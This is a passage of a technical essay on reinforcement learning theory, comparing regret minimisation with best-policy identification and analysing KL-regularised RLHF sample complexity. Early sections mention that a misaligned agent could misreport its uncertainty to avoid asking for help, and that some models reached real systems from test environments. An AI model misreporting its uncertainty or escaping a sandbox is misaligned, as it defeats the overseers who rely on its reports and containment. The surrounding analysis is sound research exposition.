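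Kosoy proposed that the adviser keep a written record of its reasoning. The adviser would not build a reactor without an explanation of how reactors work, so an agent that learns from the adviser would not do so either. This could work for plans that people can follow after reading an explanation. The adviser would have to refuse other plans, and the model's extra ability would go unused.

A model might also avoid asking. Plaut accepts in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, and presents the method as a way to train an aligned agent, not to catch a misaligned one. The method's guarantees therefore depend on the model following the algorithm.

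When no mentor is available, a model can sometimes decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut and Liaw, 2025) studies an agent that earns nothing by abstaining but can gain up to 1 or lose any amount by acting. The agent acts only on inputs within a set distance of those it already handles well, and it stops acting on a group of similar inputs once it has enough evidence that doing so causes harm. Average regret approaches zero if the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution and similar inputs have similar rewards, but this is impossible if every input is far from the familiar ones. Abstaining must also be safe, as it can be when a chatbot declines to answer but not when a car at motorway speed does nothing.

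### Recognising unfamiliar situations

The theorems assume that the learner can measure exactly how far a new situation is from those it knows, but the experimental evidence is much less reassuring. Plaut describes tests with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations were no better at deciding when to ask for help than asking on randomly chosen levels. The best method gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so the longer it went without success, the more likely it was to have asked, but this worked only because running to the wall did no harm.

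Language models did somewhat better in another experiment. Plaut's team told 12 models to stop whenever they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. On 144 simulated tasks that involved using tools, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a 0-to-3 scale, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, another language model assigned the scores, and the test did not show whether the option to stop helped more than a general reminder to be careful. Even with a higher average, the product objective requires the remaining risks to add up to almost nothing.

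### Whether simulation makes identification safe again

Kosoy limits the argument to tasks that developers can't reliably simulate. If a simulator reproduced every real trap, best policy identification would again be the right objective, because a learner could learn from crashing simulated spaceships before anyone built a real one.

The amount of testing would still be large. Suppose a model will perform $N$ tasks and the developer accepts a 1% total risk of catastrophe. The risk per task must then be at most about $0.01/N$. To show this with 95% confidence from random tests alone, the developer needs about $3/(0.01/N) = 300N$ tests without a catastrophe, or 300 simulated tasks for every real one. That might be feasible for a robot arm with one job, but hardly for a coding agent with millions of users.

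More testing in a simulator does not help if the simulator lacks the trap. In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase there. Nothing in its training determines whether breaking the vase matters. Developers can add vases to the simulator, but they can't add every object and situation the robot will meet, partly because some don't exist yet. A simulation may also fail to contain the learner, as happened when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached real systems from test environments.

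Simulation could still make asking for help more practical. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues expect initial data to greatly reduce the number of questions, because the learner would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation. A developer could identify a good policy in simulation and have the deployed model ask for help in situations where the simulator gave it no relevant experience. The model would have to recognize those situations, for example by noticing that the vase is new.

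## Does low regret in training yield a good final policy?

A learner with low cumulative regret has acted well in most rounds, so a policy taken from its training run is likely to be good. In the worst case, no method finds a good policy much more efficiently than this. On easier problems, however, a learner that ignores its losses during training can sometimes identify the best policy with high confidence many times sooner, because the most informative actions don't always earn the highest reward.

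### Recommending a past choice

The simplest way to turn a training run into a recommendation is to pick one round at random and recommend whatever the learner did in it. As Bubeck and colleagues point out, the expected simple regret is then the average regret per round:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_n]}{n}.$$

In the three-response example, the learner that played the responses 90, 5 and 5 times had a regret of 4 over 100 rounds, so a random pick would have an expected simple regret of 0.04. For the evenly spread learner, it would be 0.264. Recommending the response with the best record works better for both, but a regret bound alone guarantees the quality of the random pick.

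This method, called online-to-batch conversion, works the same way for policies. In a multi-step process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the best regret bounds grow as $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ over $K$ episodes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides this by $K$ to get an average regret of $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$, which falls to $\varepsilon$ after $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Ménard and colleagues' identification algorithm needs the same number of episodes, apart from the confidence term and smaller logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. If regret grows only logarithmically, as it can with a KL penalty, the conversion needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples, according to *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

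The weakness of the conversion is its confidence. An expected shortfall of $\varepsilon$ still allows a single random pick to be much worse. To limit that risk, theorists use Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds a threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy drawn at random, then

$$P(V^* - V^{\hat\pi} > \varepsilon) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_K]}{K\varepsilon}.$$

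The average regret has to fall to $\varepsilon\delta$ for the right side to be at most $\delta$. If the regret bound is $\sqrt{CK}$, this takes $C/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ episodes, whereas the number of episodes a good identification algorithm needs grows only with $\ln(1/\delta)$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

| Allowed failure probability $\delta$ | $1/\delta^2$ | $\ln(1/\delta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 2.3 |
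| 5% | 400 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 6.9 |

*Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2022) mentions a way to reduce the dependence on $\delta$ to about $\ln(1/\delta)$. The developer keeps all $K$ policies and draws one of them at random for each episode. With probability $1-\delta$, the average value over these draws is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. But individual draws can still be poor, and the usual definition of identification requires a single policy. A chatbot that worked this way would answer some users with an early, badly trained version.

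*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) needs the same amount of training to return a single policy. It repeats the whole training run, picks a policy at random from each run, evaluates these candidates and returns the best. If the average regret in each run is at most $\varepsilon/2$, Markov's inequality gives each candidate at least an even chance of being within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Five independent runs then all fail with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. The paper combines this method with a new regret bound that has no logarithmic factors when $K$ is large. The result is the first algorithm to match the worst-case limit for identification up to a constant, though only in some regimes. Training a large language model five times would be expensive. Five checkpoints from one run would be a poor substitute, because they learned from the same early data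 and may share its faults.

The conversion also wastes episodes when the objective gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) studies an objective in which a parameter $\beta$ sets how much extra weight very low or very high total rewards receive. Converting the best known regret bounds for this objective would take a number of episodes proportional to $e^{2|\beta|H}$ and to $1/\delta^2$. The paper's identification algorithm reduces the exponential factor to at most about $e^{|\beta|H}$. When $|\beta|H = 5$, the two exponential factors are about 22,000 and 150.

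### The lower bound on simple regret

For bandits, *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) cites a standard result that algorithms with optimal cumulative regret can also reach optimal simple regret, up to constant factors. This is true in the worst case, where the gaps between the options' average rewards are too small for any learner to reliably find the best option in the trials available. Recommending a slightly inferior option adds little simple regret, and how the learner explored hardly matters. The comparison changes if the gaps stay fixed while the number of trials grows.

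Bubeck and colleagues prove how much it changes. Suppose a learner's expected cumulative regret is at most $C f(n)$ on every problem in which each option either succeeds or fails, where $f$ is some function of the number of rounds and $C$ may depend on the problem. Take any three or more options with different success rates, all below 100%, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best two. Then there is a constant $D$ and some ordering of the options for which

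$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D f(n)}.$$

A smaller bound on cumulative regret forces a larger simple regret, whatever rule the learner uses to recommend an option. The theorem has to account for the order in which the options are listed, because a learner that always recommends the first one has no simple regret when that option is the best.

The proof uses the case where, by bad luck, the best and worst options both fail every time the learner tries them, so it has no evidence to tell them apart. If the learner recommends the best option under one ordering, the same recommendation is wrong under the ordering with those two options swapped. Averaged over all orderings, it therefore recommends something other than the best option at least half the time.

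It remains to show that such bad luck is not too rare. If an option really never succeeded, every trial of it would add to regret, so a low-regret learner can't afford many. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the success rates of the best and second-best options. In a world where the supposedly best option is useless, each trial of it adds at least $\mu_2$ to regret, which limits the expected number of trials to $C f(n)/\mu_2$. As long as the option keeps failing, the learner can't distinguish this world from the real one and behaves the same way in both. The probability that the good option fails every time is therefore at least

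$$(1-\mu_1)^{C f(n)/\mu_2}.$$

A similar calculation applies to the worst option, and multiplying the two probabilities gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the best option succeeds half the time and the learner drops any option that fails about $\ln n$ times in a row, where $n$ is the number of rounds. With a million rounds, the limit is 14 failures, which the best option reaches by chance in about one of every 16,000 runs. A learner that instead divides the rounds evenly among three options tries each more than 333,000 times, so the chance that the best one always fails is practically zero.

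The best possible cumulative regret on a fixed problem grows as $\ln n$. Since $e^{-D\ln n} = n^{-D}$, the simple regret of a learner that achieves this cannot fall faster than a power of $n$. If a learner instead samples uniformly and recommends the option with the best record, its simple regret falls exponentially. The following table applies Bubeck and colleagues' upper bounds to the responses that satisfy people 90%, 80% and 20% of the time. The low-regret algorithm is UCB, which plays the option whose average plus margin of error is highest, and here recommends the option it has played most.

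| Rounds | Bound on simple regret, uniform sampling | Bound on simple regret, UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | Does not apply yet |
| 30,000 | $4\times10^{-45}$ | $3\times10^{-8}$ |
| 300,000 | $5\times10^{-436}$ | $3\times10^{-10}$ |

This enormous difference hardly matters in practice. With a simple regret of $3\times10^{-8}$, a model that gave a trillion responses would lose as much in total as if 30,000 of them had failed completely. Bubeck and colleagues warn that the theorem is best understood as a result about very large $n$, where simple regret is often too small for a computer to represent.

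For moderate $n$, low-regret learners can even do better than uniform sampling. In one simulation by Bubeck and colleagues, one of 20 options succeeded 66% of the time and the others 50%. With 200 rounds, uniform sampling tries each option only ten times, while UCB soon concentrates on those that look promising. UCB had lower simple regret at moderate budgets, although there was no clear winner at the smallest ones. A developer with thousands of possible responses to each prompt and only a few labels is probably closer to this case than to the limit in the theorem.

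Whether regret is at its minimum also matters more than its exact amount. The parameter $\alpha$ in UCB sets the size of its margin of error. The main term of UCB's regret bound is proportional to $\alpha$, while its bound on simple regret falls as $n^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. Raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 3 increases the regret bound by about half and changes the rate of the simple regret bound from $n^{-2}$ to $n^{-4}$. This resembles Qin and Russo's finding that a small increase in regret can make an experiment much shorter.

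### When good actions avoid the informative states

A low-regret learner in a bandit can try any option at any time, but in a multi-step task it may have to take bad actions to reach the situations it needs to learn about. Wagenmaker and colleagues illustrate this with a two-branch process.

Suppose a coding agent builds a program and then chooses what to do next. The normal build works 99% of the time and fails in an unusual way 1% of the time. The agent could also break the build on purpose, which always causes the same failure. To find the best policy, it has to learn the right next step both after a working build and after a failed one.

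A low-regret learner nearly always chooses the normal build, so it sees the failure in only about 1% of episodes. Let $p$ be the probability of the failure, and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the gaps between the right and wrong next steps after a working and a failed build. Without constants, any low-regret learner needs at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta_1^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p\,\Delta_2^2}$$

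episodes to identify the best policy. A learner that can break the build as often as it likes avoids the factor $p$ in the second denominator. With $p = 0.01$, both gaps equal to 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the low-regret learner needs about 30,300 episodes and the free explorer about 600.

Most of those 30,300 episodes teach the agent something worth very little on average. If the agent builds normally but always takes the wrong step after a failure, it loses 0.1 in 1% of episodes, or 0.001 per episode. With a tolerance of 0.01, this policy is acceptable, and the low-regret learner needs only about 300 episodes to learn the right step after a working build. A larger gap after a failure would make the mistake more harmful but also quicker to detect. If that gap were 1 instead of 0.1, about 300 episodes would be enough for that branch too.

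The extra knowledge matters if a developer needs exactly the best policy, or if deployment leads to the rare branch more often than training did. For example, if 30% of users' builds fail in this way, the average loss from the wrong step is 0.03 per episode, 30 times as much as in training. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* draws a similar distinction for problems without transitions. A policy can have low simple regret despite a poor action in rare situations if its average is good, while finding the best action in every situation can take many more samples.

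*Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2021) uses the same fact to prove better regret bounds. Its example is a self-driving car that runs a red light at a crowded junction and is about to crash. Steering could make the crash slightly less severe, but a car that learns to obey traffic lights doesn't need to learn how to steer after ignoring one. This reasoning is sound if the car can only get into that situation through its own mistakes. But if another driver runs the light, the car is in much the same position through no mistake of its own, and its low regret in training provides no evidence that it can steer well there.

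Requiring low regret can greatly increase the number of episodes needed to find even a near-optimal policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems with $S$ states in which the best first action gives the learner very little information. For small enough tolerances, a low-regret learner needs at least on the order of $S\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ episodes to find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, so halving the tolerance doubles this minimum. Their algorithm, MOCA, finds the exact best policy after a number of episodes that grows as a power of $S$, however small the tolerance.

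The number of episodes MOCA needs depends on the gaps and on how easily the learner can reach each state. Like BSAD, it works backwards from the last step. It steers towards states it still needs to study by replacing the real reward with an artificial one, which gives 1 for each visit to a state-action pair on its list, and running a low-regret algorithm on that reward. Low regret therefore helps identification when the reward is for exploring, but it causes trouble when the learner must achieve it on the task itself while still learning how to do that task.

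How much of this applies to preference training depends on the task. In standard RLHF, a learner can't reach rare prompts by giving worse answers, so unless the developer chooses the prompts, every learner has to wait for the rare ones, whether or not it keeps regret low. An agent that edits files or runs commands does face the two-branch problem, and it is sensible to train it with deliberately broken builds in a sandbox.

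### A loss that grows with the number of features

A large problem has too many states for a learner to study each one separately. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2022) assumes that $d$ known features describe every combination of state and action, and that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. A learner can then use what it observes in one state to help predict what will happen in another.

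The PEDEL algorithm starts with a list of candidate policies. In each round, it finds the combinations of features that would best separate the remaining candidates, explores to measure them, and removes the policies that are clearly worse. It then halves the tolerance and repeats.

Wagenmaker and Jamieson describe a two-step problem on which PEDEL finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy after about $\ln(d/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, plus terms that grow with $d$ but only logarithmically with $1/\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a low-regret learner whose guarantee holds for all linear problems needs on the order of $d\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes on the same problem. With $d = 100$ features, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the main terms are about 76,000 episodes for PEDEL and 3 million for the low-regret learner, and the ratio between them approaches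 $d$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

This is stronger evidence against relying on low regret than the build example, because the loss affects even the search for a near-optimal policy. A developer can't avoid it by ignoring rare branches. But the result covers only one specially designed problem, and PEDEL is not a practical alternative because, for the numbers above, its list might need on the order of $10^{400}$ policies to be sure of including a near-optimal one on any linear problem.

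### Uniform-PAC: limiting mistakes of every size

Online-to-batch conversion gives a guarantee about a policy drawn at random from the training run, but developers usually release a late version of the model. A regret bound guarantees little about the last policy. Suppose a learner plays the best policy except in episodes 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it plays the worst one. After a million episodes, it has played the worst policy only seven times. Its regret grows logarithmically, but if training stops at exactly a million episodes, the last policy is the worst possible.

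*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses a construction of this kind to prove that an algorithm can satisfy a regret bound that keeps growing, however slowly, and still make infinitely many serious mistakes. In medicine, an algorithm with optimal regret could keep giving some patients the worst treatment forever, as long as it did so less and less often.

A PAC guarantee in their sense limits $N_\varepsilon$, the number of episodes in which the learner's policy falls short of the best by more than $\varepsilon$. Unlike the identification standard, it doesn't require the learner to stop and output a policy. A learner can also satisfy it without ever improving beyond the tolerance. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a learner that lost 0.005 in every episode would meet the guarantee and still lose 5,000 units over a million episodes.

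Dann and colleagues therefore propose a criterion called uniform-PAC, which limits mistakes of every size at once. An algorithm meets it if

$$P\big(\text{there is an } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ with } N_\varepsilon > F(1/\varepsilon, \ln(1/\delta))\big) \le \delta,$$

where $F$ is a polynomial that may also depend on the numbers of states, actions and steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner then makes only finitely many mistakes above any given size, so its policies converge to the best one. If $F$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, its regret also grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes.

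The UBEV algorithm achieves this by changing the margin of error. Many low-regret algorithms use a margin proportional to $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, where $T$ is the time elapsed and $n is the number of times the learner has tried an action in a given state. This margin grows while an action goes untried, so the learner returns to every bad action infinitely often. UBEV's margin is roughly $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, which depends only on $n$, so UBEV can permanently stop trying a bad action.

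Uniform-PAC also reduces the number of episodes needed before a randomly chosen past policy is likely to be good. If at most $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes have bad policies, the share of bad policies falls to $\delta$ after $C/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ episodes, compared with the $C/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ episodes given by Markov's inequality. At $\delta = 0.05$ that is 20 times fewer, although the Uniform-PAC guarantee can also fail with probability $\delta$.

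That possible failure is unavoidable, because Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can combine a finite limit on the number of small mistakes with slowly growing expected regret on every bandit problem. To make finitely many mistakes, a learner must eventually stop trying an option that looks inferior. Occasionally that option is the better one and gave low rewards by chance, so the learner loses the difference in average reward in every later round. The regret bound from uniform-PAC therefore holds with high probability, but not on average over all runs.

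### Adding a stopping rule to a low-regret learner

Uniform-PAC guarantees that the bad episodes will end, but the learner can't tell when they have ended. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann, 2022) studies BPI-UCRL, an algorithm that explores much like a low-regret learner but also has a rule for when to stop. It keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each action's value and always takes the action with the highest upper estimate. It stops when the highest upper estimate and the highest lower estimate at the start of the episode differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then recommends the policy that always takes the action with the highest lower estimate.

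Tirinzoni and colleagues prove the first instance-dependent bound for an algorithm of this kind. When every action has a predictable result, BPI-UCRL is close to the best possible, with a gap that depends only on episode length. When results are random, the bound contains the lowest positive probability with which any policy reaches each state and action. In the build example, this is the 1% chance that a normal build fails, even though the agent could cause the failure every time. They conjecture that optimistic exploration cannot avoid this dependence in the worst case.

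Similarly, for dueling bandits, where the learner compares pairs of options, Wang and Ding describe a 2025 method that turns any regret-minimising algorithm into one that identifies the best option. However, the weak regret of the algorithm proposed with it grows as $N\log N$ with the number of options $N$, while the best possible rate is $N$. For multi-step problems, *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* describes regret algorithms with added stopping rules as early work whose rates later researchers proved suboptimal on particular problems.

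A learner can also become good long before its stopping rule triggers. Tirinzoni and colleagues construct a problem with many optimal actions, on which a low-regret learner soon acts almost perfectly. The number of episodes it needs to bring its average regret down to $\varepsilon\delta$ grows only with the logarithm of $SA$. Yet any algorithm that must guarantee an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy on every problem needs a number of episodes proportional to $SA$, because it has to check that none of the other actions is better. A developer therefore can't decide when to stop by dividing an instance-dependent regret bound, which contains unknown gaps, by the number of episodes.

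Testing the final policy separately would take far fewer trials. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 18,400 independent trials are enough to estimate a policy's average reward to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many states and actions there are. The test doesn't measure how far the policy falls short of the best one, but its average reward may be more useful for deciding whether to release a model.

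## Does staying close to a reference model remove the difference?

The KL penalty that keeps a trained model close to its reference policy speeds up learning under both objectives, but it doesn't make them the same. The penalty changes which policy is best, and therefore how much a learner loses by choosing a worse one. Regret can then grow very slowly, and a learner can find a nearly optimal policy from far fewer samples. Part of this gain comes from the fact that the best policy under the penalty is easier to learn.

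Theorists of these fast rates usually write the weight of the penalty as $1/\eta$, so $\eta$ is the inverse of the $\beta$ used earlier for the KL penalty. If $R(x,a)$ is the reward of response $a$ to prompt $x$ and $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,a)\right] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right],$$

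and the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(a\mid x) \propto \pi_0(a\mid x)\, e^{\eta R(x,a)}.$$

The best policy therefore multiplies each response's probability under the reference by a factor that grows with the reward. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equally often, and they satisfy people 90%, 80% and 20% of the time.

| $\eta$ | Share of the 90% response | Share of the 80% response | Share of the 20% response | Average reward lost by not always giving the best |
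|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% | 37.7% | 20.7% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.07% | 0.027 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 0.000005 |

With $\eta = 1$, the best policy under the regularised objective gives the worst response a fifth of the time. A learner that follows this policy for 100,000 rounds has no regularised regret, but its ordinary regret is about 18,000. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret might not have the best possible ordinary regret.

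### Why small errors cost only their square

Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward, so a small error in the estimated rewards can make the learner pick a different response. If a learner overestimates response B relative to response A by 0.1, it may choose B even though A is better by almost 0.1. Halving the error only halves the worst possible loss.

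With a penalty, the same error only shifts the probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally good, the reference model gives each half the time, and $\eta = 1$. The best policy then does the same. A learner that overestimates B by 0.1 gives it 52.5% of the time, which lowers the objective by 0.00125. An error of 0.05 lowers it by about 0.0003, a quarter as much. The objective curves smoothly around its maximum, so a small deviation from the best policy lowers it very little.

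For a single prompt, the loss is exactly $\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and this divergence grows with the square of a small error. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that the loss is at most $\eta$ times the squared error in the reward, averaged over responses from a policy between the learned one and the best one. Estimation errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ samples, so their squares shrink as $1/n$. Reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $\eta/\varepsilon$ samples instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

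### Fewer samples for a nearly optimal policy

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) had already studied best policy identification for the penalised objective in multi-step processes, and there too the number of episodes grows as $1/\varepsilon$. Zhao and colleagues proved the rate for RLHF with a two-stage method. The learner first collects feedback on responses from the reference policy, estimates the reward and computes the best policy for that estimate. It then collects feedback on responses from this new policy and estimates the reward again from all the data. For ratings on a fixed scale, leaving out the size of the reward class, the number of samples is on the order of

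$$\max\left(\eta^2 D^2,\ \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The coverage coefficient $D$ is small if the reference policy's responses are varied enough that a reward model accurate on them can't be badly wrong on other responses. Poor coverage lengthens only the first stage, whereas in earlier analyses it multiplied the total number of samples needed. When the feedback consists of comparisons, the bound also contains a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 2.7 for $B=1$ and 22,000 for $B=10$.

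Zhao and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which is the smaller of $\eta/\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$. The penalty therefore helps only when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is below $1/\eta$. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, finds the same transition in multi-step processes where a simulator lets the learner try any action in any state. Leaving out the number of states, actions and steps, the required number of samples is $1/(\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon, 1/\eta\})$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this gives:

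| $\eta$ | Samples, up to the factors left out | Saving compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100-fold |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10-fold |
| 100 or more | 10,000 | None |

Liu shows that the penalty is not a shortcut to the policy with the highest reward. With a uniform reference policy, the penalised optimum is within $\frac{1}{\eta}H\log A$ of the best attainable reward, where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ measures how far ahead the rewards count. To reduce this difference to $\varepsilon$, the developer must make $\eta$ so large that the problem again needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The fast rate applies instead to finding the best compromise between reward and closeness to the reference.

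At the other extreme, a very strong penalty makes learning unnecessary. For a single response with a reward between 0 and 1, the reference policy is within $\eta/8$ of the optimum. With $\eta = 0.08$, it is 0.01-optimal without any training, no matter how bad its responses are.

### Logarithmic regret

The two-stage method has good sample complexity, but it depends on the coverage of the reference policy. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* removes that condition by exploring deliberately. Its algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses it knows little about, then samples from the policy that would be best if these optimistic rewards were true. If the true reward is one of $N$ candidate functions, regret over $T$ rounds is at most on the order of

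$$\eta\, d\, \log(NT).$$

Here $d$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how often reward functions that nearly agree on earlier data can still disagree on new data. To score a new prompt and response, we find the two candidate reward functions that disagree most about it relative to how much they disagreed on all the earlier data, then square this relative disagreement and cap it at 1. The eluder dimension is the largest total score that any sequence of $T$ prompts and responses could produce. For a bandit with $K$ unrelated options it is at most about $K\log T$, but it can be very large for rich classes of reward functions.

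Ji and colleagues prove that, with $K$ options, regularised regret must grow at least as fast as $\eta K\log T$ in the worst case. KL-UCB's regret is within about a factor of $\log T$ of this bound. Once $\eta$ exceeds about $\sqrt{T/K}$, regret grows as $\sqrt{KT}$, as in an ordinary bandit. With ten options and a million rounds, that threshold is $\eta \approx 316$. At $\eta = 1$, the lower bound is about 140, compared with about 3,200 for the ordinary rate, ignoring constants.

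The penalty speeds up regret minimisation and identification alike, so their worst-case rates still roughly match, as they do without a penalty.

### When a learner can explore without trying

The penalty does change how much deliberate exploration a learner needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a learner that adds no exploration bonus. In each round it shows one response from the policy that is best under its current estimates and one from the reference policy, then updates the estimates. Its regret is also logarithmic in $T$, even if people's preferences are circular, so that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

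This works because the best policy still gives every response that the reference policy gives. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues prove that every candidate for the best policy gives each response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times as often as the reference does. With $\eta = 1$, a response that the reference gives 10% of the time will appear at least about 3.7% of the time, whatever the learner's current reward estimates are. An ordinary greedy learner could drop a good response after a few unlucky trials and never try it again.

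Wu and colleagues' bound still contains the eluder dimension. In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed it. Any two policies that the learner could use differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$ in how often they give a response. Data from every earlier round is therefore informative about the current policy, and the expected squared error in round $t$ is at most on the order of $e^{2\eta}/t$, apart from logarithmic factors. Adding up $1/t$ over $T$ rounds gives about $\log T$, so total regret is on the order of

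$$\eta\, e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log(NT).$$

The new bound replaces the eluder dimension with the factor $e^{2\eta}\log T$, so it is better than KL-UCB's only if the eluder dimension is larger than this factor. Over a million rounds, the factor is about 100 for $\eta = 1$, 5,600 for $\eta = 3$ and 7 billion for $\eta = 10$. Wang and colleagues' simulation, with three prompts and three responses, fits this pattern. The greedy learner had lower regret when $\eta$ was small or moderate, but deliberate exploration did better once the penalty was weak enough (large $\eta$).

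### Regret on the top-ranked response

In all these results, the learner must get the probabilities right. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, asks only whether it has found the best response. A language model's temperature controls how random its output is, and at temperature zero it always gives its first choice. Kang therefore uses "temperature-zero regret", which scores only the response $\hat a_t(x)$ that the learned reward ranks highest:

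$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_x\left[R(x,a^*(x)) - R(x,\hat a_t(x))\right].$$

Here $a^*(x)$ is the truly best response among those the reference policy can give. The total is simple regret added up over the rounds. Kang proves that for ordinary greedy training, this total stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. The same holds for online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

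Small errors in the learner's response probabilities explain the difference from earlier results better than the policy's deliberate randomness, which is Kang's explanation. The learner can settle for good which response is best, but it can always improve the exact probabilities. If it thinks A is better than B by 0.9 when the true difference is 1, it ranks them correctly but still gives them in slightly wrong proportions. These errors shrink with more data, but the regret they cause adds up to $\log T$. Kang argues that regularised regret keeps growing after the learner has found the best response because the policy still gives other responses some of the time. But the benchmark $\pi^*$ is just as random, so a learner that knew the reward exactly would have zero regularised regret in every later round.

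The proof of Kang's theorem assumes that, for almost every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a minimum gap. It also assumes that the set of candidate reward functions contains the true one and is small enough for a finite list to approximate it closely.

Under these assumptions, a reward estimate within half the minimum gap of the truth picks the right response every time. Only finitely many sets of first choices are possible, so the average loss is either zero or above some fixed amount. When the responses come from the reference policy, any candidate with wrong first choices predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least some amount $g$. Because the trained policy keeps giving all those responses, its own data preserves a fraction of this difference. Each round then adds evidence against the wrong candidates, and the probability that one of them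 still fits best after $t$ rounds is at most $2Ne^{-ct}$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. The sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite, which bounds the regret.

Kang tested this in a simulation with six responses, each described by five features, and a uniform reference policy. Total temperature-zero regret over 200 rounds, averaged across 50 runs, was 7.5, 5.9 and 5.5 for $\eta = 1$, 2 and 3. The average gap between the best two responses was 1.9, so 7.5 is equivalent to only about four wrong first choices. Almost all the regret came in the first 100 rounds. The simulated learner drew its second response from the reference policy, so it explored somewhat more than in the theorem, where both responses come from the current policy.

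### How large the fixed limit is

If $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss in a round, Kang's limit is

$$\Delta_{\max}\left(1 + \left\lceil \frac{\ln(2N)}{c}\right\rceil + \frac{1}{e^{c}-1}\right).$$

When $c$ is small, the limit is therefore roughly proportional to $1/c$. For $K$ responses per prompt and rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the theorem gives

$$\frac{1}{c} = \frac{128\,(\ln K + 2B)^2\, e^{4\eta B K}}{g^2}.$$

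With two responses per prompt:

| $\eta$ | $B$ | $1/c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | about $2{,}100/g^2$ |
| 1 | 1 | about 2.8 million$/g^2$ |
| 0.1 | 5 | about $800{,}000/g^2$ |
| 1 | 5 | about $3.4\times10^{21}/g^2$ |

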